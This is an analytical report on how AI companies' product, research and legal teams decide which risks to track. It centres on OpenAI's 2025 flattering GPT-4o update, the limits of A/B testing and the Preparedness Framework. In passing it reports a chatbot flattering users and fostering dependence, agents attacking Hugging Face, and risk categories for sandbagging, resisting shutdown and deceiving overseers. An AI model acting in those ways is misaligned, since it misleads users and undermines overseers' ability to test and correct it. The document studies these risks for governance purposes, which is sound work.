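Live conversations are weak evidence about very rare disasters. Suppose a company checks 1.5 million randomly chosen conversations and finds no attempt to make a biological weapon. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as two in a million (three divided by the sample size). With 100 million conversations a day, that would be up to 200 attempts daily. The department could search every conversation instead, but a capable attacker might disguise the request or divide it among several accounts. If the company waits for a confirmed case before it takes the risk seriously, that first case could be a catastrophe.

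A department that watches customers also can't see what a model does before it has customers. According to Fortune (2026), an internal monitoring tool alerted the company to unusual activity when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack would not have shown up in any customer's chat.

Even when a customer is involved, much of the harm may happen outside the company's own service. The scammers in OpenAI's February 2026 report posed as a dating agency, law firms and US officials, and used social media accounts alongside ChatGPT. OpenAI could see them drafting messages, but the victims read those messages on other companies' services and sent their money through banks. A scammer who wrote 5,000 messages that everyone ignored and one who wrote 20 and took a widow's savings would each count as one banned account. OpenAI would need information from banks, the police or the victims to tell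 which did more damage.

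## What does a product team measure before a launch?

A product team decides what goes into a product and when a new version is ready. Before a launch, it mostly measures whether the new version works better than the old one, whether people prefer it, and whether they use it more. In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to ChatGPT that did well on these measures, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people. The company published a detailed account of its mistake, and reporters later interviewed many of its staff.

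### How OpenAI reviewed an update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked new versions of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Staff scored each version offline on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as maths and coding, and on its personality and general usefulness. Experienced model designers also spent time talking to it, which the company informally called a "vibe check".

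OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide. OpenAI also had some tests for deception and made-up facts, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. In A/B tests, it gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use.

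Someone who becomes dependent on a chatbot isn't malicious, and may rate it highly and use it every day. A model that encouraged dependence could therefore have passed all of these checks except, perhaps, the designers' conversations.

### The April 2025 update

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. Each had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In this stage of training, the model writes answers, the reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind of answer that scores well.

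OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For example, if a user describes a poor business plan, a frank answer might score 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 3 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. The frank answer wins by 7.0 to 5.8 if user ratings make up 20 percent of the total, but loses by 7.0 to 5.5 if they make up half. The flattering answer scores higher once user ratings make up more than a third of the total, even if nobody intended to make the chatbot flattering.

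Sycophancy was already a known risk. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the case cites a 2023 Anthropic study, which found that models that predict which answers people will prefer often chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a more accurate one.

According to the New York Times investigation in Khaleej Times, OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update and kept the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the answers from one of these versions, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

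Some of the expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says they were more worried about its tone and style, and that the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if staff talked about the problem but had no formal place to record it. OpenAI's leaders considered holding back the update because of the unease about the model, but launched it because users had responded well.

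No release test measured sycophancy, so the testers had no number to compare with the A/B results. OpenAI's Model Spec, its written guide to how models should behave, did discourage sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the release process did not yet include their work.

Some of that research raised doubts about the figures that helped HH win. In autumn 2024, OpenAI safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Either way, a rise in daily use isn't clearly good news.

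OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, and on Monday they began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

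That earlier version, known as GG, was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. But GG had also improved ChatGPT's maths, science and coding, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains by reverting to an even earlier version.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence against the model was a tester's judgement. The company also planned to add sycophancy tests to the release process, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

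### Engagement goals

OpenAI did not always pay much attention to how often people used its products. Nick Turley, who had worked at Dropbox and Instacart and became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told reporters that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track use by the hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues, who were more used to judging a demonstration by whether it impressed people, asked why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure.

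Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the reporters that the company looks at whether people return because it shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". The company calls its aim "healthy engagement". But a return rate doesn't distinguish a student who gets help with algebra every evening from someone who can't stop talking to the chatbot. The company needs a second measure to know how much of the engagement is healthy, and its release process didn't have one in April 2025.

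Staff had worried about emotional dependence long before then. In 2020 OpenAI's technology powered Replika, an app that let people create AI companions, and many users fell in love with theirs. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, asked the company's model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbingly detailed guidance. She told the reporters that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together.

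Another warning came in March 2025, a month before HH, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman asked a few senior colleagues to look into it.

*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) blames ChatGPT's flattery on a mistake in training and testing, and rejects the common suspicion that OpenAI did it on purpose to keep users coming back. Lambert spoke to leading people who train model behaviour at several AI companies, and reports that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". That may well be true of the people who do the training. But if they make a dozen versions and the company chooses the one that users return to most, it will still favour behaviour that brings people back.

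Lambert also gives a simpler reason why the testers lost the argument. AI researchers make their careers by improving scores, so they tend to trust a measurement over a feeling. With perhaps hundreds of scores to look at before a release, they can easily assume the scores cover everything important. This would have been a problem even at a company that didn't care how often people used its chatbot.

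Return rates remained important after the rollback. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees. He wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. The goal gave the ChatGPT team a reason to want a warmer chatbot just as other staff were finishing new tests for emotional reliance, though it doesn't prove that anyone relaxed a safety standard.

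### Why an A/B test can miss a serious harm

Even a company that counts a harm in its A/B tests may not detect an increase, because serious harms are rare. Suppose a new version of a chatbot raises the share of users who return each day from 50 to 51 percent. The company accepts a 5 percent risk of finding a difference where none exists (the significance level) and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one (the power). It can calculate the number of users it needs in each group as follows:

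n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates under the old and new versions, 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power. To detect a change from 50 to 51 percent, the company needs about 39,000 users per group.

Suppose the new version also raises the share of users who suffer a serious harm from 0.15 to 0.20 percent. The company needs about 110,000 users per group to detect that change with the same reliability. With 39,000 per group, it should expect about 59 harmed users in the old group and 78 in the new one, a gap of about 20. The gap has to reach about 23 to be statistically significant, so the test has about a 39 percent chance of detecting the harm.

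The company would probably see more users return, find no significant increase in harm, and launch. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so an increase of 0.05 percentage points in the share of users harmed would harm another 250,000 people.

A company of that size could run a larger test. Two groups of 110,000 would include fewer than one in 2,000 of its users, and the worse version would harm about 55 extra people during the test. The company could also accept weaker evidence of harm. The usual 5 percent rule makes it unlikely that a false alarm will stop a good update. If the company looked only for increases in harm and accepted a 20 percent risk of a false alarm, the original test with 39,000 users per group would detect this increase about 80 percent of the time. Most false alarms would only delay the update while the company ran a second test.

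Errors in counting harmed users increase the number of users the company needs. If the detector finds every harmed user but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, that number rises from 110,000 to about 172,000 per group.

By November 2025, OpenAI was measuring responses to users in distress during A/B tests. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) warns that the results "have wide error bars" because bad responses were extremely rare and the tests were relatively small. The company keeps measuring after launch to get more precise figures, but by then users already have the new model.

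### How later releases test for reliance and sycophancy

OpenAI publishes the results of its safety tests in documents called system cards. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reported the first results of the new emotional reliance tests on October 27, 2025, six months after the GPT-4o rollback.

GPT-5.1 went through the new tests the following month. The version for everyday chat gave an unacceptable answer in 5.5 percent of the emotional reliance tests, up from 1.4 percent for the October version of GPT-5. OpenAI called this a slight regression and launched the model. The questions are deliberately difficult, so ordinary users would see far fewer bad answers, and the August version of GPT-5 had failed 31 percent of the time. Still, the failure rate had almost quadrupled in a month, and the early A/B results, though uncertain, also suggested a regression.

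By August 2026, OpenAI was using simulated users who hold long conversations with the model and react to what it writes. *GPT-5.6* (2026) explains that the test counts every unacceptable message, not just a bad final answer. This makes it better suited to measuring emotional reliance, because reliance may develop gradually. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of several models released together, did about as well as its predecessor on reliance and mental health. On self-harm, the share of unacceptable messages rose from 3.3 to 9.9 percent, a statistically significant increase.

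OpenAI launched it anyway because experiments with real users had shown no increase in bad responses. The company promised to investigate why simulated conversations had given a different result. The simulations may have been too artificial, or the experiments may have been too small to detect a change in such rare responses. A product team that wants to launch has an incentive to believe the more reassuring result.

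OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the company's next major model, Astra, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in the simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Separate tests check whether the model avoids romantic role-play with users under 18 and avoids presenting itself to them as a substitute for real relationships. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) also includes results for MentalHealthBench, a test that the company developed with more than 80 licensed experts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), the test covers everyday problems, such as a difficult relationship, as well as emergencies.

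It is harder to tell how OpenAI now tests for sycophancy. Neither the GPT-5.6 card from August nor the Astra card has a section named for sycophancy among its safety, health and alignment tests. OpenAI may cover it under another heading or test for it without publishing the results. The company does seem to have a way of comparing models. Silberling (2026) reported in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

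A single overall score for sycophancy might hide problems with particular subjects. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's 2026 finding that Claude was sycophantic in 38 percent of conversations about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships, two subjects that Anthropic described as exceptions. A test made up mainly of questions about work or coding would show a much lower rate.

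Outside organisations can check some of this. In August 2026 Transluce, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published a test of 77 model versions from several companies, using more than 50,000 simulated conversations with people in crisis. Newer models handled obvious crises much better, but sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide. Transluce doesn't need a product team's permission to publish, but it relied on OpenAI and Anthropic for anonymised information about how real users talk to chatbots.

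### The case for safety staff in product

Safety specialists on a product team can question a design before their colleagues have spent months building it. They can see how customers use the product, and they work beside the engineers who can change it. The ethics staff in the interview studies often had none of these advantages.

The GPT-4o case supports part of this argument. Once OpenAI's staff agreed that HH was a mistake, they changed its instructions the same night and replaced it within about two days. Few safety teams outside a product department could have moved so quickly. Distance between departments also seems to explain why there was no test for emotional reliance. Researchers were studying the problem, but the people preparing the launch had no way to measure it.

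Working close to the product didn't give the testers much influence. The Model Behavior team had helped shape ChatGPT's voice for years, but according to Khaleej Times it still checked HH only after the A/B tests, when the company already had a favourite. Access to user data didn't help much either, because the A/B tests measured approval and use.

The quick repair may also be a poor guide to how quickly a company would fix other harms. Users were mocking ChatGPT in public, so fixing it was good for the product as well as for safety. People who depend on a chatbot are less likely to complain. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. A less validating model became the default more than three months after the rollback. Part of the delay may have been technical, since restoring an old model is easier than training a better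 one.

OpenAI could have closed the gap between research and product without moving any staff, by requiring every update to pass a test that its researchers had written. It did roughly this in October 2025, nine months before the safety and research teams merged, and with the same person running safety systems as before the GPT-4o launch. By then OpenAI had been through an embarrassing rollback and a wrongful-death lawsuit, and either could have made its leaders more willing to measure emotional reliance.

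Safety staff in a product team would probably need their own goals, because a specialist whose bonus depends on raising daily users by 5 percent has the same reason as the rest of the team to launch a version like HH. Better evidence for putting safety staff in product teams would be a case where the team held back an update over emotional reliance even though the A/B test showed more people coming back every day.

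## Which risks does a research department track?

A research department can look for harms that no user has suffered yet. Its staff can test a model during training, and they know how to get the best performance out of it. Researchers at the leading AI companies have mostly studied sudden, severe harms and how models behave in the laboratory. They have published much less about what happens to people who use a chatbot for months.

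### From a threat model to a safeguard

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework begins with a threat model, such as a novice who wants to make a known biological weapon. For the High threshold, OpenAI compares what that person could do with the model's help to what they could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The date matters because a comparison with last year's chatbot would make each increase in risk look small, even though the increases could add up to a dangerous one.

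Experts then write test questions that cover the whole process of making such a weapon, including how to solve problems in the laboratory. Staff run automated tests on every model the framework covers, and decide in advance which score would suggest that a model has crossed the threshold. They test a version that almost never refuses, with the best tools available, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. OpenAI still treats any single result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better way to use the model. In uncertain cases, staff can order slower studies, such as laboratory experiments with people.

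When a model scores high, the company's Safety Advisory Group looks at all the evidence and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, staff list the ways the harm could still happen, choose safeguards for each and decide how to measure whether they work. To stop a malicious user, they might monitor conversations, give access only to trusted customers or train the model to refuse harmful requests. A model that might cause harm on its own needs different safeguards, such as limits on the systems it can reach.

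In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks for Astra. After more tests, it confirmed the rating in September.

When OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in 2025, the newsletter ailabwatch pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had worked out suitable safeguards, and the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting the document after it had found that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold.

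### The five criteria

OpenAI runs this process for three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability qualifies only if the risk it creates meets all five criteria below. OpenAI hasn't published an assessment of emotional dependence against these criteria, so the last column applies their wording to what is known about chatbot users.

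| Criterion | What it requires | Help with a biological weapon | Emotional dependence on a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal pathway from the capability to severe harm | Met: a novice gets past problems that would have stopped them | Probably met: users withdraw from other people and rely on the chatbot in a crisis |
| Measurable | Capability tests that closely track the potential for severe harm | Largely met: experts can test knowledge and planning without making a weapon | Doubtful: the harm depends on the user and may take months |
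| Severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Met: a single attack could do this | Possibly met, if many separate cases count together |
| Net new | An outcome that existing tools, such as those of 2021, couldn't produce at the same scale or cost, or for the same attacker | Met, if the novice would otherwise have failed | Doubtful: people fell in love with Replika's chatbots in 2020 |
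| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly remedy | Met: an outbreak may be impossible to contain | Mostly not met: dependence grows slowly, and the company can change the model |

Emotional dependence most clearly fails to meet the last criterion. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o within about two days of deciding that it was a mistake, and nobody can recall a pathogen like that. The harm to a user who has died by suicide can't be undone, but the criterion seems to be about the outcome as a whole, and a company that notices dependence spreading among its users has time to act. The weakness in this reasoning is that it assumes someone is monitoring users for signs of dependence.

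Harms that affect users separately could still meet the severity criterion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in 2023, defined a catastrophic risk as one that could severely harm or kill "many individuals" or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The 2025 version replaced "many" with thousands, but its definition doesn't require the deaths or injuries to happen in one event. About 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. If one in 400 of them eventually came to grave harm because of it, that would be 3,000 people. Nobody knows the real rate, which could be far lower.

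Whether a harm is measurable depends partly on how much a company has spent on measuring it. OpenAI added emotional reliance tests to its release process six months after it published the criteria. The tests still don't meet the criterion, because they score a model's replies and can't show whether people become dependent on the model. A harm can therefore be left off the list because nobody has developed a good test for it, and then receive less funding for a test because it isn't on the list.

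OpenAI says it sets the bar this high so that the most severe risks receive attention in proportion to their size. This is reasonable, because if the people who test for help with pathogens also had to track twenty more common harms, the common ones would produce most of the incidents and probably take up most of the week. OpenAI also has other safety teams and rules for lesser harms. But a Tracked Category comes with compulsory tests and conditions for release, so leaving a harm off the list means forgoing those requirements. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the blog thezvi, objected that in the new version "key risk areas are being downgraded and excluded". Persuasion was one of the areas OpenAI removed.

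OpenAI dated the new version of the framework April 15, 2025, and nine days later began releasing a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT overly flattering. The framework applies to an incremental update only if it brings an unexpectedly large increase in capability, so the staff who ran it could have done their work perfectly and still had no reason to check whether ChatGPT had become too agreeable.

The third Tracked Category, AI self-improvement, shows that the criteria also leave room for judgement. Self-improvement doesn't injure anyone directly, but OpenAI is concerned that AI could speed up AI research so much that new dangers appear faster than people can find and control them, with consequences the company calls "hard-to-predict". It set the Critical threshold partly by the pace of its own work. A model reaches the threshold if, for several months, it lets OpenAI produce each new generation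 of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. A research department is well placed to measure this because the evidence comes from its own projects, whereas it would find it much harder to learn how a year of using a chatbot had changed someone's friendships.

That comparison suggests that access to data influences what researchers track. But OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's Frontier AI Framework partly inspired the five criteria. If companies borrow definitions from one another, a safety team's position in its company can only partly explain which risks the company tracks.

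### Research Categories

OpenAI keeps a second list for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet all five criteria. It calls them Research Categories, and in April 2025 there were five:

- **Long-range autonomy.** A model could carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.
- **Sandbagging.** A model could do worse on a safety test than it would in real use.
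- **Autonomous replication and adaptation.** A model could copy itself, gather resources and resist being shut down.
- **Undermining safeguards.** A model could deceive its overseers or sabotage the controls on it.
- **Nuclear and radiological.** A model could help someone obtain such a weapon.

OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for these capabilities, and to publish summaries where it can. Some are on the list because they would weaken other protections. For instance, if a model can sandbag, a low score on a biology test no longer shows that the model is safe. In that case, OpenAI plans to find a way around the problem or assume the worst plausible score.

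The nuclear category is there for a different reason. Much of the knowledge needed to build a working weapon is secret, so OpenAI can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting. OpenAI also cites physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting nuclear material. A nuclear explosion would clearly be severe and irremediable. Being hard to measure can therefore help keep a risk off the main list, even if it is one of the catastrophic risks that researchers care about most.

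Emotional dependence appears on neither list. OpenAI mentions research on emotional well-being in the framework only when it explains how it will handle persuasion outside the framework.

### What researchers publish

Publications can be used to compare research across companies. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classified 1,178 of them as work on safety and reliability. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from six American universities: Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington. The researchers split credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

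Safety and reliability made up 16 percent of the companies' work, compared with 12 percent of the universities'. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, which mostly concern a model before release. Strauss and colleagues estimate that only 15 to 35 percent of the papers on testing dealt in any depth with models in use. The estimate is rough because it comes from two AI models that searched titles and abstracts.

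The researchers also searched for keywords about high-stakes uses and risks, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). These keywords appeared in 4 percent of the companies' generative AI papers and 6 percent of the universities'. Both percentages include papers that weren't about safety, so they don't show what share of safety research was about models before release.

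The companies wrote about 43 papers for every 100 from the universities, but the ratio varies widely by subject. If the companies had divided their papers among subjects as the universities did, they would have written about 43% as many papers as the universities on each subject.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Company papers expected at the usual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 23 |
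| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 23 |
| Behaviour, including sycophancy, persuasion and addictive features | 16 | 6 | 7 |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 12 |

Companies wrote only about a third of the expected number of papers on misinformation, but twice the expected number on accuracy. This fits the interview studies, in which ethics staff got furthest when safety and quality coincided, because a more accurate chatbot is a better product. Companies and universities did roughly the same, very small amount of work on behaviour, and none of the papers dealt with addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots. Corporate incentives can't fully explain this, since university researchers have no chatbot to sell and don't report to a product manager. They also have little access to real conversations, which would make such research difficult.

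Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and an intellectual tradition of treating the model itself, rather than how people use it, as the main source of danger. They didn't compare departments within a company. If the tradition matters as much as they think, who a company hires may affect its research more than who those researchers report to.

An earlier study by Delaney and colleagues (2024) also examined companies' safety research and the incentives behind it, but covered only technical work done before release. Strauss and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with that study's, but they used some of its data, so the two studies aren't fully independent evidence.

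### Publications and internal work

A count of papers is a poor measure of a company's safety work. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their collection, yet Anthropic's account bans alone require a great deal of work on those subjects. Trust and safety staff ban accounts, report to the police and build new detectors, and they have little reason to write for a journal.

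The method also misses some research. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, where OpenAI now publishes its results on emotional reliance. They searched for "addictive" and "sycophancy" but not for words such as "loneliness" or "emotional reliance". OpenAI and MIT began their study of ChatGPT users during the period they searched, and the search could have missed a paper on such a study because of its wording. The search for papers from Meta was incomplete as well.

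Companies may also withhold results. Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that Google DeepMind may have published less to protect its competitive position, and they argue that detailed records of how people use a chatbot could expose a company to lawsuits. Either motive would affect some subjects more than others. A company has more reason to publish a paper about a model misbehaving in an artificial test, which can make the company look responsible, than one about customers becoming dependent on its product, which could be used against it in court. Companies may therefore know more about their users than their published research suggests.

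Publications still show which risks outsiders can check. If a company studies users' dependence on its chatbot in private, nobody else can point out mistakes in the research or use its methods to test a competitor's chatbot. But publications don't show how research departments divide their staff and computing power among subjects. Companies rarely disclose this information, which is needed to learn which risks the departments track.

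### The argument over merging safety with research

Mark Chen justified merging OpenAI's safety and research teams in July 2026 by saying that safety staff needed to be involved earlier. He wrote in a memo that, because of the faster pace of releases, the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before" (quoted by the site traeai from WIRED's report).

OpenAI's own framework gives this argument some support. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, so someone has to test it before training is finished. The tests also require a version that rarely refuses and the best available tools, and the researchers building the model are the most likely to have both. If they discover a problem early, they may be able to change the training, whereas a reviewer who first sees the model a few weeks before launch can usually only ask for a filter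 or a delay.

Critics cited by The Next Web fear that the safety team would be less independent if the people who build a model also judge whether it is safe. The safety staff would report to the head of research, whose success depends on finishing training better models, and a finding of Critical capability could halt that training.

This pressure can skew a result without anyone falsifying it. Suppose a score of 70 percent would suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. The model scores 62 percent with standard tools, and would score 74 if staff spent another two weeks improving them. A team eager to release has good reason to stop at 62 and describe the test as complete. OpenAI's rule that testers must use the best available tools is meant to prevent this, but somebody still has to decide when the tools are good enough. An independent team would have less reason to stop early, although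 it might lack the skill to reach 74.

The Astra finding shows that the merged structure can still produce unwelcome results. But a dangerous cyber capability would have been unusually hard to play down that summer, when the attack on Hugging Face was in the news. A better test would be a model that came close to a threshold when few people outside the company were paying attention.

Chen was right that coordination was a problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that leaders handling an incident on July 5 were unaware of the significance of related warning signs that an internal team had noticed in late May. A shared superior can help warnings pass between teams, but only those that report to that person. Merging safety with research does little for a warning that has to reach security staff, or one that starts with a trust and safety reviewer who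 notices that some users seem to be online constantly.

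## Which risks do legal and policy departments track?

Legal and policy departments learn about many risks from outside the company. Lawyers follow statutes and lawsuits, while policy staff follow politicians, regulators and the press. These departments may therefore take up a harm that researchers and product teams have neglected, but their attention depends heavily on which harms have already led to laws or lawsuits.

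### OpenAI's compliance framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes for regulators how the company assesses large-scale risks. Several senior people can propose changes to it, including the general counsel, the head of safety systems and the chief information security officer. The legal department oversees this process, decides with colleagues which changes the document needs, and chooses what to consider in a yearly review, such as new laws, new model capabilities and incidents at other companies. Important changes go to a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent, and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for following the EU code of practice. By contrast, the Safety Advisory Group oversees the older Preparedness Framework and approves the threat models behind it.

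The legal document covers four risks:

- **Cyber offence.** A model could make large, sophisticated cyberattacks easier or more damaging.
- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.** A model could help someone design, obtain or use them.
- **Harmful manipulation.** Someone could use a model to distort people's behaviour on a large scale, for example to interfere in an election.
- **Loss of control.** People could become unable to direct, change or shut down a model reliably.

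The list in OpenAI's legal document includes nuclear weapons, which the Preparedness Framework treats only as a Research Category. But the document's upper capability tiers describe only chemical and biological threats, so listing nuclear weapons does not give OpenAI a way to measure that risk.

The second and third tiers for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons closely follow the High and Critical thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those for AI self-improvement, which was already a Tracked Category. Manipulation has no detailed tiers yet. The document is therefore most precise about risks that researchers could already measure. A legal duty can put a risk on a company's list long before the company has a good test for it.

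### The laws behind the list

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

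OpenAI uses much of the same language, including the list of crimes, in its section on loss of control. It mentions "greater than 50 fatalities" and leaves out serious injuries, but gives this figure as one example of severe harm, not as a complete definition.

The EU code of practice is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to assess the same four risks that OpenAI lists. The code calls these systemic risks, the EU's legal term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models.

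The AI Act defines systemic risk more broadly, to include harm to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and the code asks companies to look for risks beyond the four. A company could argue that emotional dependence on chatbots threatens public health and add it to the list. OpenAI therefore stopped at four partly by choice.

### Harm to many separate users

OpenAI's two documents set very different thresholds for severe harm. In the legal document, severe harm includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. In the Preparedness Framework, it means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the Preparedness Framework's threshold is 40 times as high for deaths and 200 times as high for financial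 damage.

| Invented case | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| An engineered pathogen kills 10,000 people | Severe enough | Severe enough |
| One cyberattack on hospitals kills 200 people | Too few deaths | Severe enough |
| A chatbot contributes to 3,000 separate suicides over several years | Enough deaths, but the harm builds up slowly and the company can change the model | No single incident with more than 50 deaths |
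| Scammers use a chatbot to take $2,000 from each of a million people | Too little damage | $2 billion in total, but probably not in one incident |

The lower threshold also covers medium-sized disasters, such as the attack on hospitals. It does little for users harmed separately, because each death or theft would normally count as its own incident.

California's definition probably wouldn't cover any harm from a faulty update like the flattering version of GPT-4o, because a chatbot that flatters people isn't helping with a weapon, committing one of the listed crimes or escaping control. This would probably be true even if a lawyer argued that the update was a single incident, however many people it affected, because any harm had one cause.

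Lawmakers had a reason to focus on single disasters. If a company causes one death, the family can sue and a court can order the company to pay, but no company could compensate all the victims of an engineered pandemic, who might number in the millions. The weakness of the single-incident rule is that 3,000 separate deaths can do as much harm as one disaster, but a company that tracks only the risks listed in the frontier laws has no duty to add them up.

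### How companies shape compliance

Companies can also influence what it means to obey a law. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued this in *Working Law* (2016), a book about discrimination in American workplaces. Civil rights laws banned discrimination but were vague about what employers had to do. Employers responded by writing policies, creating complaint procedures and opening equal opportunity offices, which Edelman called symbolic structures. Over time, judges began to treat these measures as evidence that an employer had complied, often without checking whether they reduced discrimination. Some worked well, but a company could also benefit legally from measures that didn't.

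Ari Waldman, a law professor, applied the argument to privacy in *Industry Unbound* (2021), for which he interviewed privacy staff, lawyers and engineers at technology companies. In his account, privacy departments produce assessments, audits and training that help a company show it has complied, while its engineers keep designing products that collect as much data as before. Many of the privacy staff believe in their work, but they spend their time on tasks that the company can document and gradually come to think of privacy in terms of those tasks.

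The findings in Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan's *Privacy on the Ground* (2015) are more hopeful, and suggest that an unclear law can lead to more than paperwork. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed privacy officers in the United States and four European countries, and found that some in the United States and Germany had real influence over business decisions. American law was fairly vague, but an active regulator and public anger over data breaches made it risky to do only the minimum. Privacy officers had to anticipate what customers would object to, and companies gave them enough authority to act on it.

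These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because Bamberger and Mulligan focused on privacy leaders at companies with good reputations in the privacy field, while Waldman also talked to the engineers who built the products. A privacy officer can sincerely describe a strong programme that engineers barely notice. The product managers who had never heard of their own company's ethics team are a similar case.

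Edelman's theory could also explain the risks on OpenAI's list. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, covered cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. These are close to the four risks in the 2025 EU code. Officials may have adopted categories that companies were already using, although both could have taken them from the same researchers. If the categories did come from companies, a company can now cite its legal duties as the reason for tracking risks it chose itself.

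The single-incident threshold can help show whether the law is changing OpenAI's behaviour or the legal document only describes existing practice. The law is changing behaviour if the company delays or alters a model because it could contribute to 200 deaths, when the Preparedness Framework would have allowed its release.

### Meta's chatbot rules

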